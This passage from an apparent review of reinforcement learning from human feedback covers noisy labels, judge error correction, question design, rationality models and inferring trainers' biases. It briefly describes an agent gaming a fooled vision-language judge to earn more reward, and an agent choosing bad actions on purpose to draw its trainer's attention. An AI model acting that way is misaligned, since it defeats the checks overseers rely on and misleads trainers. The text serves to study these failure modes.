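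A small difference in consistency matters so much partly because one wrong action, such as wiping where the cup stands, could make an attempt fail. For a job of 15 steps with advice on a quarter of them, an adviser who is right 80% of the time gives at least one piece of wrong advice in 54% of attempts, compared with 17% for one who is right 95% of the time. The robot in this experiment carried out advice immediately, but wrong praise only changes the probability of an action, so an agent that learns from praise should tolerate more errors.

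Cruz and colleagues also found that the agent with the highest score taught less well than one with a much lower score that had practised both ways of cleaning the table. The highest scorer had practised almost only the shorter way, so it couldn't give useful advice to a learner that had taken the longer one. Its errors were concentrated in situations it rarely visited, so asking it for advice more often wouldn't have helped.

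### Filtering out wrong labels

*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) tested how well Deep COACH learns from incorrect feedback. A program labelled each action as good or bad, then reversed a random share of the labels. In Cart Pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Deep COACH still learned with 40% of labels wrong when feedback was unlimited. When feedback was limited to 1,000 labels, performance deteriorated badly and the agent lost what it had learned.

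If labels are +1 or −1 and a fraction p of them is wrong, the average label for a correct action falls from 1 to 1 − 2p. At p = 0.4 the average is only 0.2, and the labels vary almost as much as coin tosses. When 10% of labels are wrong, the majority of three is right 97% of the time, but when 40% are wrong, it takes about 65 labels for the same action before the majority is right 95% of the time.

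CANDERE-COACH tries to find the wrong labels. It first trains a classifier, a network that predicts whether the teacher should approve of an action, on a small set of correct labels. Cart Pole needed 20 to 25 of these and Lunar Lander, a harder task, 150. As the agent learns, the algorithm does the following with each batch of feedback:

1. It ranks the labels by how strongly they disagree with the classifier's predictions.
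2. It keeps the labels that disagree least. If 30% of labels are wrong, it keeps 70%.
3. It reverses some of the labels that disagree most.
4. It trains both the policy and the classifier on the result.

With 30% of labels wrong, the method beat Deep COACH in all three tasks tested, even when Deep COACH started with the same correct labels. In Cart Pole, filtering without reversing any labels eventually raised the share of correct labels from 70% to about 95%. With 40% wrong, the full method still did best, but it was unstable in Cart Pole and didn't reach the passing score in Lunar Lander. The method also depends on accurate initial labels. When these had errors too, it worked well with 10% or 20% wrong but got worse at 30%.

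These errors were easier to filter than most human ones because they were random, equally likely for every action, and occurred at a known rate. If a trainer makes the same mistake every time, the wrong labels are consistent, and a classifier that keeps training on them may learn the mistake. Li and colleagues also assumed that each action in each situation has one correct label, which isn't true of policy-dependent feedback. With such feedback, the filter could reverse a justified scolding because it conflicts with earlier praise. The researchers plan to test the filter on other kinds of error and with human trainers.

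### Correcting for a known error rate

A recent alternative keeps every label and adjusts its value. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents to carry out tasks on a computer by clicking and typing. A vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, looked at the final screen and judged whether the agent had succeeded. If the judge passes a fraction e₋ of failures and rejects a fraction e₊ of successes, the corrected reward is

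(judgement − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

where the judgement is 1 or 0. For example, if the judge passes 10% of failures and rejects 30% of successes, a pass becomes 1.5 and a rejection −0.17. Real successes then average exactly 1 and real failures exactly 0. The correction makes the reward noisier, because dividing by 0.6 multiplies the variance by 2.8. For a judge so poor that the divisor is 0.2, the variance would be 25 times as high.

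Sumyk and Kosovan estimated the error rates from a separate set of tasks with known outcomes. The table gives the share of test tasks completed when they trained a separate agent for each operating system.

| Test | No further training | Raw judgements | Corrected judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| Linux | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

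These gains are hard to attribute to the removal of bias. For a single operating system, the correction subtracts one constant and divides by another. Like evenly generous praise, this doesn't change the average direction of the update. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge this, but note that the scale of rewards can affect training in practice. The correction should matter more for one agent trained on all three systems, because the judge's error rates differ between them, but the gain over raw judgements was smaller in that case, at 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points. Better scaling could therefore plausibly explain much of the improvement.

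Errors are more harmful when they depend on what the agent does. If the judge is easily fooled by a particular kind of screen, the agent can earn more reward by producing that screen, and a single pair of error rates can't correct for this. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest estimating the rates separately for each type of task or application. They also warn that the rates may change as the agent improves and reaches screens that were rare when the rates were measured.

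## What should the agent ask, and how?

The remedies described so far deal with errors after the trainer has made them. A designer can also prevent some errors by changing what the agent asks or how it asks. The wording of the question, the range of possible answers and the behaviour shown to the trainer all affect the variance and bias of the answers.

### How much can one answer tell?

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among n equally likely answers carries log₂ n bits, which is the most information one answer can carry in a format with n options.

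| Question | Clips to watch | Possible answers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this good or bad? | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| What score from 0 to 10? | 1 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Which of two is better? | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Which is better, or are they about equal? | 2 | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| How much better, on a slider with 21 positions? | 2 | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| What is the order of these four? | 4 | 24 | 4.6 bits |

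People's answers carry much less information than the answer format allows. Georgiou and colleagues found that people scoring a card-playing robot from 1 to 10 used only about seven of the ten numbers on average. A ranking of four clips implies six comparisons, but each clip appears in three of them, so a person who misjudges one clip can get three comparisons wrong. Averaging therefore removes less of this error than it would with six separate questions.

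The formats are also prone to different biases. A trainer who is equally generous to every clip gives scores that are all too high, but still picks the better clip in a comparison. However, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that a person comparing two bad clips can't say that both are bad. A designer could combine formats, but Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that each type of feedback may bring its own bias.

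### Judging the same clip twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured how much people's answers vary when they see the same behaviour twice. Ninety online workers judged a robot arm trying to press a button. Half answered "good" or "bad", and half gave a score from 0 to 10. Everyone judged 100 three-second clips and then, without knowing it, the same 100 again. The table compares the workers' agreement with themselves to the agreement expected if they had answered at random, with every answer equally likely.

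| What counts as agreeing | Observed | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| Same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| Scores within 1 | 58.2% | 26% |
| Scores within 2 | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as verdicts if small differences don't matter. Even with a tolerance of 2, random scores would agree less often than random verdicts. Real scores cluster, so chance agreement between them is probably somewhat higher than 40%.

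The 76.3% agreement rate for verdicts also gives a rough value for C, the consistency that Policy Shaping needs. If each verdict independently matches the person's settled opinion with probability C, two verdicts agree with probability C² + (1 − C)², so C is about 0.86. This estimate reflects only variance, because a person who makes the same mistake both times still agrees perfectly.

People's standards drifted too. Between the two viewings, the average answer moved by more than 5% of the scale for 74 of the 90 people, upwards for 48 and downwards for 26. The robot behaved identically both times, so the change can't be due to the robot improving. The drift was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 people who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who gave verdicts. Scoring took hardly any longer than giving verdicts, at just under 30 minutes in both groups.

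Scores also differed more between people, and using them directly as rewards didn't help. TAMER agents that learned from raw scores, with 5 subtracted so that low scores became negative, did slightly worse on average than agents that learned from verdicts. Yu and colleagues then added a filter called STEADY, which adapts to each person's scale:

1. It splits the person's first 20 scores into a high group and a low group, at their average.
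2. It adds each new score to whichever group keeps the two groups further apart.
3. It treats the score as praise or criticism according to its group, and gives it more weight if it is far from the other group.

Agents trained with STEADY earned 4.2 points more than agents trained on verdicts, on a scale from −50 to 14. So the scores contained extra information, but the agents could use it only after allowing for each trainer's habits. The trainers gave all their feedback on recorded clips, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter works when a trainer's standards rise with the agent's ability.

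### Scoring with earlier examples in view

Drift might be smaller if people could see how they had scored similar behaviour before. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface that keeps four earlier examples on screen with their scores. Two have the predicted rewards closest to the new example's, and two have the most similar movements. The trainer can revise the old scores or skip the new example. A simulated arm learned to press a button from about 300 human scores. Only a handful of people took part, and all of them could see the earlier examples, so the test did not measure how much the examples helped.

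The method gets a lot out of each score by comparing it with all the others. Three hundred scores give 44,850 pairs, whereas 300 comparisons give only 300. For two scores that are d apart, the training label for "the higher-scoring example is better" is

1 − 1 / [2(d + 2)²]

A gap of 1 gives a label of 0.94 and a gap of 2 gives 0.97, which seems too confident for human scores. In the button-pressing experiment, 42% of repeated scores for the same clip differed by at least 2. For those pairs, the formula would give a probability of at least 97% that one of two identical clips was better. The examples on screen may make repeated scores more consistent, but a designer should measure this before relying on such labels.

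R4, Kharyal and colleagues' method, uses only the order of the ratings. At each update it takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalises the difference between each clip's rank and its class. R4 therefore doesn't assume that the step from 3 to 5 equals the step from 5 to 7, and Yu and colleagues say people may not perceive such steps as equal. Eight people each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated tasks. They could use as many classes as they liked, and chose between 4 and 12. Agents learned faster with R4 than with an earlier method that gives each class a fixed range of returns. The participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. They didn't try comparisons, so the study doesn't show which format is easier, but Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found ratings less demanding than comparisons.

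### Asking how much better

A slider lets people show which of two clips they prefer and how strongly. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) tested it against a three-way choice between the first clip, the second, and "about equal". Participants taught a robot to serve a drink the way they liked, choosing, for example, between a path over a hot pan and one behind it. One experiment used random questions and had 18 participants, and another used carefully chosen questions and had 14. Participants answered ten questions in each format, then ten test questions with the slider.

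Models trained on slider answers predicted the test answers significantly better than models trained on three-way choices, but the test favours the slider because the test answers were also given on a slider. When people watched the robot's learned behaviour, they liked the results of the two formats about equally. They found the three-way choice slightly easier and no less expressive.

Noise may explain why the slider's advantage was so small in practice. Wilde and colleagues used pilot trials to set the standard deviation of the noise at 0.35, on a slider that runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If people's intended positions are spread evenly along the slider, this much noise reduces the information in an answer from 4.4 bits to at most about 0.9 bits. A three-way choice with the same noise carries about 0.7 bits.

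In simulations with much less noise, Wilde and colleagues scored how closely the learned reward matched the true one, with 1 being a perfect match. After 20 questions, the score was 0.64 with random questions and a three-way choice. Using the slider raised it to 0.75, choosing the questions well raised it to 0.77, and doing both raised it to 0.86.

### Choosing the question

Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for plates, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. It could halve the possibilities by asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, but nobody could see the difference. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use this example to argue that a good question must be one that the person can answer. They choose the question with the highest information gain:

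gain = H(answer) − average H(answer | hypothesis)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first H is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second H, which is subtracted, is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew what the person wanted, so it measures how hard the question is for the person.

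Suppose there are only two hypotheses, that the owner likes fast movement or slow movement, and they are equally likely.

| Question | P(A) if fast | P(A) if slow | H(answer) | Average H given the hypothesis | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s (A) or 2 m/s (B)? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 5.1 m/s (A) or 4.9 m/s (B)? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lift the plate (A) or drop it (B)? | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

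The robot is equally unsure how the owner will answer the question about 5.1 and 4.9 and the one about 8 and 2. But an answer of "A" about 8 and 2 raises the probability that the owner likes fast movement from 50% to 90%, while the same answer about 5.1 and 4.9 leaves it at 50%. The question about dropping the plate is easy to answer, but both kinds of owner would answer it the same way.

An older method, volume removal, scores a question only by how evenly the robot predicts the answers will split, so it gives the 8-or-2 question and the toss-up the same score. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same clip twice gets the highest possible score under this method. Volume removal works in practice only because the search for questions usually stops before finding that one.

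They also tested both methods with people, 15 in simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) applies the same rule to a robot that learns from demonstrations as well as comparisons.

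The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If the owner answers "A" to the 8-or-2 question, another question of the same quality is expected to yield only 0.21 bits, and after a second "A" the next is expected to yield 0.03. If the designer decides that a question must yield at least 0.1 bits to justify the owner's time, the robot should stop after two questions. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it is best to stop as soon as no available question is expected to yield enough information to justify asking it.

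All these calculations assume that the model of the person is right. Suppose people choose 8 metres per second 90% of the time, whatever they want at home, because it looks more impressive on video. The robot would calculate a gain of 0.53 bits when it had learned nothing about what they want. An easy question reduces variance, but it doesn't correct an error that people make confidently.

### Ties and skipped questions

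When people can't see a difference between two clips but have to choose one, they may answer at random, which adds variance, or always pick the clip on the left, which adds bias. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" button and assumed that people notice only differences above a certain size. With the setting they used, a person calls two equally good clips a tie 46% of the time, but only 10% of the time if one clip scores 3 points higher. The button reduced wrong answers and sped up learning in the simulations, but participants in their user studies didn't have it.

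"These are equally good" is evidence that the two clips' rewards are close, while "I can't tell" may only mean that a clip was unclear. If the interface has one button for both answers, the algorithm will learn that confusing clips are equally good. Discarding all of these answers avoids this mistake, but it also discards the real ties and leaves the reward model with too many clear-cut cases.

### What people compare when they judge a clip

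Even a person who answers carefully may not be comparing what the algorithm assumes. The usual assumption, in methods such as that of Christiano and colleagues, is that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the total reward within the clip. They might instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning that it falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. For a clip of several steps,

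regret = sum over steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

The star means that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Each term is the negative of the advantage under the best policy, whereas COACH uses the advantage under the agent's current policy.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery game in which the two can disagree. A vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the game. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination, and two coins behind it aren't worth the detour. The best possible total is then 40.

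| Three-move clip | Partial return | Best total still to come | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −3 | 43 | 0 |
| Away from it, collecting two coins | −1 | 37 | 4 |

With the usual logistic formula, a person who judges by partial return prefers the coins 88% of the time, and one who judges by regret prefers the move towards the destination 98% of the time. If the algorithm assumes partial return but the person judges by regret, it has to infer that coins are worth less than they are, or that moving towards the destination is good in itself.

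According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Knox and others found in 2022 that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, and that assuming people choose by regret produced better reward functions. In that research, chance played no part in the results of actions. When it does, a person who judges by results can also disagree with one who judges by regret. If the vehicle enters a tunnel with a random exit, it may come out beside its destination or hit a sheep and lose 50 points. Regret depends on whether entering was a good decision, while someone who judges by results gives credit for luck. The choice between regret and partial return matters much less for language models, because raters usually judge a whole answer as a single step.

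### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

A designer can choose an algorithm that fits people's answers or, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to do, help people give answers that suit a given algorithm. They taught all participants the rewards of the delivery game, so everyone had the same goal and could differ only in how they compared paths.

In one experiment, the interface showed some people the partial return of each path and others the regret, without telling them to use it. Each group had about 40 people. Both groups' choices fitted the displayed quantity significantly better than a control group's did, and the reward functions learned from them led to near-optimal behaviour more often. A real system couldn't display these numbers, because it would need to know the reward already.

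The researchers then taught people to work out either regret or partial return for themselves, with ten people in each group. Their choices again moved towards the model they had learned. Training in regret also led to better reward functions, but training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones, even though the answers now fitted the algorithm's assumption more closely. One possible reason is that most short clips end before the destination, so people who count only the reward inside the clip reveal nothing about the 50 points for arriving, which regret takes into account.

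Training was less reliable when people had to apply it to a different game. After learning one of the rules in the delivery game, participants judged the paths of a spaceship in a new game with different rewards. Those who had learned partial return still used it, but the answers of those who had learned regret fitted the regret model no better than the control group's. They also reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret while learning a new game was too tiring. A simpler method is to change only the wording of the question. This made people's answers fit the chosen model significantly better for some models and settings, but not all.

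Such training corrects an error if it changes only how people report what they want. This was easy to arrange in the delivery game, because participants took their goal from the instructions. If people instead judge a home robot by their own wishes, and have learned to count only what happens inside a clip, they may prefer a robot that moves smoothly towards the stairs to one that jerks away from them. If no clip shows the fall, the algorithm never learns that they mind it. Their answers fit the model perfectly, but the training has distorted their preference. A designer could check for this by showing trainers the resulting behaviour and asking, in ordinary words, whether it is what they wanted.

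Training away an answer that differs from a person's private opinion can also be a mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who knew their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it norms they thought it should have. Such an answer isn't an error under the definition of bias used so far, because it expresses what the trainer wants the system to learn.

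### Signals people give without meaning to

An agent can also collect feedback without asking for it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes conscious feedback from implicit feedback, such as facial expressions. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) uses the brain's response to seeing a mistake. A classifier estimated the probability p that an action looked wrong, and a simulated robot arm received an extra reward of 0.5 − p, multiplied by a weight. At a weight of 0.3, the average success rate rose from 22% to 37%, but at 0.5 it fell to 14%. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to noise in the brain signals, which may have made the arm too cautious. The recordings came from an existing dataset in which 12 people watched a different robot, so the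 study did not test how people would react to this arm.

### What the agent shows its trainer

Metz, Lindner and colleagues also point out that teaching works better if the learner communicates back. Sophie's trainers may have stopped scolding because it seemed to have no effect. A designer could fix this by having the agent undo its last action after a scolding, for example by picking up the spoon it has just put down. The trainer would then see that the scolding had worked and which action the agent had applied it to. If that was the wrong action, the trainer could object before the agent had learned much from the mistake. The agent would also get another try from the same state while the trainer was still watching. This doesn't work for actions that can't be reversed, such as breaking an egg.

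An agent can also show when it is unsure. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi mention that researchers have used Sophie's kitchen to study how this affects users. A robot that pauses and looks from the bowl to the tray invites help when help is most useful, as a question with high information gain does, but lets the trainer decide what to say. This seems a better way to get attention than choosing bad actions on purpose, as the agent Knox and colleagues built in 2012 did. However, the robot can show only the uncertainty it calculates. If its reward model is wrong but the calculated uncertainty is low, the robot won't hesitate, and the trainer may look away when it most needs help.

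A display of the agent's performance could show trainers whether their feedback is working and encourage them to continue, but its usefulness depends on which measure it shows. When the task has no programmed reward, the easiest measure to show is the praise that the reward model predicts. This can be high even when the agent is failing, as it was for Knox and Stone's circling cars. A trainer who watched predicted praise would have seen what looked like steady success and might well have kept praising. A count of completed attempts would have revealed the problem.

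## Can an agent learn its trainer's biases?

Better questions reduce a trainer's errors but don't remove them, so the agent still needs a model of those errors. The designer can assume a model in advance or have the agent learn one from the trainer's behaviour. Most designers assume one, and they nearly always choose the same model.

### One number for human error

The Boltzmann model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to any number of options and adds a number for how reliably the person chooses. If option i has value vᵢ, then

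P(choose i) = e^(βvᵢ) / (sum over all options j of e^(βvⱼ))

Here β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. With two options, β multiplies the difference between their values. An option's value can be the total reward in a clip or, in regret-based models, how close the behaviour comes to the best possible.

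*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Jeon and colleagues derived the model from the principle of maximum entropy. The model describes the most random way of choosing that earns a given average value, so it requires the fewest assumptions about the person.

It also covers signals that don't look like choices. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) treats an emergency stop as a choice among all the moments when the person could have pressed the button. Suppose a robot's total reward would be 0 if it stopped at once, 1 after one step, 2 after two and −1 after three. The chance that the person stops it after two steps is 64% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Metz and colleagues describe six kinds of feedback as choices, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations.

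### Careful people and large differences

Suppose a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time. If β is 1, the gap in value between the options is 1. If the designer assumes that β is 3, the inferred gap is only 0.33. The choices determine only the product of β and the gap, which is 1 in both cases. Collecting more choices makes the estimate of that product more precise but doesn't separate β from the gap, so the designer can't tell a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones.

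An error in β often does no harm. If β is wrong by the same factor everywhere, every learned reward is too large or too small by the same factor. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that such scaling leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The scaling matters when the algorithm adds the learned reward to something with its own scale, such as a programmed reward.

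It also matters when people are more reliable about some things than others. Suppose a robot's owner can easily see how fast it carries a plate but has a poor view of whether it walks on the rug, and the designer assumes β = 1 for both.

| Question | True gap | True β | Better option chosen | Gap inferred at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly or fast? | 0.5 | 3 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Round the rug or over it? | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 |

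If the robot has to choose between going fast round the rug and going slowly over it, the owner would prefer it to go round by a margin of 0.5, but the robot concludes that going over is better by the same margin.

### Measuring the parameter

Ghosal and colleagues measured β separately for each kind of feedback. They gave people a known reward function, asked for feedback that fitted it, and found the β that made this feedback most probable. Because the reward was known, so was its scale. The robot then used these values of β to learn unknown rewards.

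In simulated grids, β was fitted to 20 pieces of feedback, and the robot then learned from five more. When the simulated person was very unreliable, the fitted β gave much better results than a default of 1 and nearly matched the true value.

Overestimating β was worse than underestimating it. Suppose a robot is considering two hypotheses, that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1. A really is better, but the person picks B by mistake. This answer multiplies the odds of the wrong hypothesis by e^β:

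| Assumed β | Odds of the wrong hypothesis multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 10 | 22,000 |

A robot that stops asking once it is confident would stop after this one mistake if β were set to 10. At β = 0.3 it would need more answers, but they would give it a chance to correct itself. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing a low β when there is no good estimate.

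A low guess for β causes problems if the robot also chooses what kind of feedback to ask for. A demonstration is a choice among every possible way of doing the task, so a reliable person's demonstration is very informative, but an unreliable person's will probably reveal little. A comparison has only two options, and the robot can pick two that differ in a useful way. In the simulations, demonstrations were therefore more informative at high β and comparisons at low β. In one test, where β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, a robot that assumed 1 for both chose worse questions and learned less.

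Seven people then tested the method by giving comparisons and demonstrations for five reward functions, using slippery controls that made demonstrating hard. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, and helped most when the robot could choose between the two types of feedback. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample was very small, and the method relies on people giving feedback for an assigned goal the same way they would for their own. A person who is generous to their own robot might judge a robot more strictly in a calibration exercise.

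### How wrong can the model be?

The Boltzmann model treats every mistake as noise, but many mistakes are systematic. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a small reward because a larger one is out of sight. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong model did far more harm than irrationality the robot knew about.

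Fitting β can reduce some of this error. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three biases, and a fitted β helped with short-sightedness and with a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment, but not with optimism. The β that best fitted an optimistic person varied a lot from one reward function to another, so a value measured on known tasks didn't carry over to new ones. Even when fitting helped, a robot given the exact bias often did much better.

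*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a nearly correct model of a person isn't good enough in the worst case. For any task with continuous actions, any set of observed actions and any assumed model, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose true reward is far from the one the robot infers. Such a person would be very odd, though. In the paper's example, the person is a billion times more likely to choose from a tiny range of actions around the one the robot happened to observe, but only if the person's true reward has a particular extreme value.

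Hong and colleagues then ruled out such cases by assuming that the probability of an action is a smooth, single-peaked function of the reward's parameters (strong log-concavity). Under this assumption,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

where c measures how sharply peaked the function is. The error in the human model is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities (KL divergence), averaged over the situations the person reaches. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the reward's error.

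The guarantee can be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues give an upper bound on the model's error when a person's discount factor is wrong. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.99, the bound is 720, which is too high to rule out any error that matters.

Their experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad, and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them and tested models ranging from a near-perfect player to this imitation. The closer the model was to the human policy, the more accurately it inferred the pad's position, with no sudden failures. This was an easy test, because the reward had only one unknown number and the researchers combined all ten people's play into a single policy.

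### The same behaviour with opposite goals

An agent could instead try to infer the trainer's goals and biases together, from everything the trainer does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent can't separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which contains all the person's biases and turns those wants into behaviour, the only part the agent sees.

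In the garden-path experiment, for example, one group of teachers praised any step that kept the dog on the path, even a step away from the house. All of these explanations fit:

| What the teacher wants | How the teacher gives praise |
|---|---|
| The dog at the house | Teaches the path first and the direction later |
| The dog on the path, facing either way | Praises exactly what they want |
| The dog kept away from the house | Always teaches the opposite of what they want |
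| Nothing | Presses the button by reflex |

We can specify each explanation so that they all predict the same praise in every situation, and then further observation can't rule any of them out. Whatever the agent does next, it will incur at least half the maximum possible loss under some reward that fits the trainer's behaviour.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner, and argue that it doesn't help:

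1. Any explanation that fits can generate the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. So it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. "Wants exactly what they do" and "wants nothing and does this" each add only a line or two to that program, so they are among the shortest explanations.
3. Reversing the true explanation takes two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner, so it is about as short as the truth.
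4. The true explanation has to specify the size of every bias. For example, an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The truth is therefore probably longer than the explanations in step 2.

They prove the first three steps for any reasonable programming language, but only argue for the fourth. The third step alone is a problem, because an agent that can't tell a goal from its opposite might do the worst thing possible.

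This problem differs from the usual ambiguity about rewards, in which several goals would lead a rational person to act the same way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that watching people in several environments can reduce that ambiguity. Doing so doesn't help if the agent also has to guess how rational those people are.

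### Assumptions that break the tie

People guess each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that an agent needs such assumptions too. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two of them. The first is that people are close to optimal, and the second is that the agent knows what people want in some tasks and can learn their biases there.

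Their demonstrators were 12 simulated agents moving around grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged risk, and half also made random mistakes. A neural network learned how a demonstrator turns rewards into actions, and the researchers then used it to infer the reward from new actions. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that an agent earned by acting on the inferred reward, averaged over all 12 demonstrators.

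| Model of the demonstrator | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from optimal behaviour | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is what Armstrong and Mindermann's argument predicts. Either assumption was enough to make learning work.

The neural network also introduced errors. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known tasks. Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of its flexibility. This seems true only for demonstrators who don't make random mistakes. When an otherwise optimal demonstrator made Boltzmann errors, the exact planner earned 8.7% and the network 91.4%.

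The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle. The network that used known rewards needed 7,000 tasks, while Ghosal and colleagues needed only 20 pieces of feedback to fit β. Models of the trainer face the usual trade-off between bias and variance. A single parameter can't represent most biases, while a network can represent almost any bias but needs far more data than a trainer would provide.

Collecting several types of feedback also helps by exposing conflicts between them. If a person's demonstrations suggest that they want a robot to go over the rug and their comparisons suggest the opposite, at least one type must be misleading. But the agent still needs a reason to trust one more than the other, such as the slippery controls in Ghosal and colleagues' study.

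The extra assumption can also come from another AI system. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a language model estimate the probability D that the answer a person preferred reflected a known cognitive bias. Each comparison then got its own rationality parameter:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

The designer chooses the threshold θ and the steepness k. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05, so one sound answer has more influence than three biased ones.

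Horter and colleagues trained language models on simulated preferences that favored the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β reduced this to about 1.7%, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. Training with a separate β for each comparison instead raised it to 67.6%.

The method worked only for biases that the judge could recognise. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points where the judge picked out the biased answer more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point where it was right less than 55% of the time. The questions had known correct answers. When people disagree about what is good, a judge could treat an unusual opinion as a bias and give it almost no weight. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

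### Changing what the person sees

An agent can also test for a bias by changing what happens to the person. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is necessary. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed with unknown probabilities, like slot machines, and learns from the results. A biased user misperceives some of the results. An observer sees only the user's choices.

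To a user who mistakes half of all losses for wins, two machines that pay out 20% and 60% of the time seem to pay out 60% and 80% of the time. An unbiased user whose machines actually pay out 60% and 80% of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues proved that, with a fixed bias like this, an observer who sees only the choices can't do better than guessing which user is biased. Their classifiers were right 50% of the time even after 800 choices. An observer who also knew the real payouts could tell the users apart, which is another argument for calibrating on known tasks.

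Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In the model, a user who is confident in a machine sees most of its losses as wins, and so can stay with a bad machine forever. After 1,000 choices, simulated users with this bias had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones.

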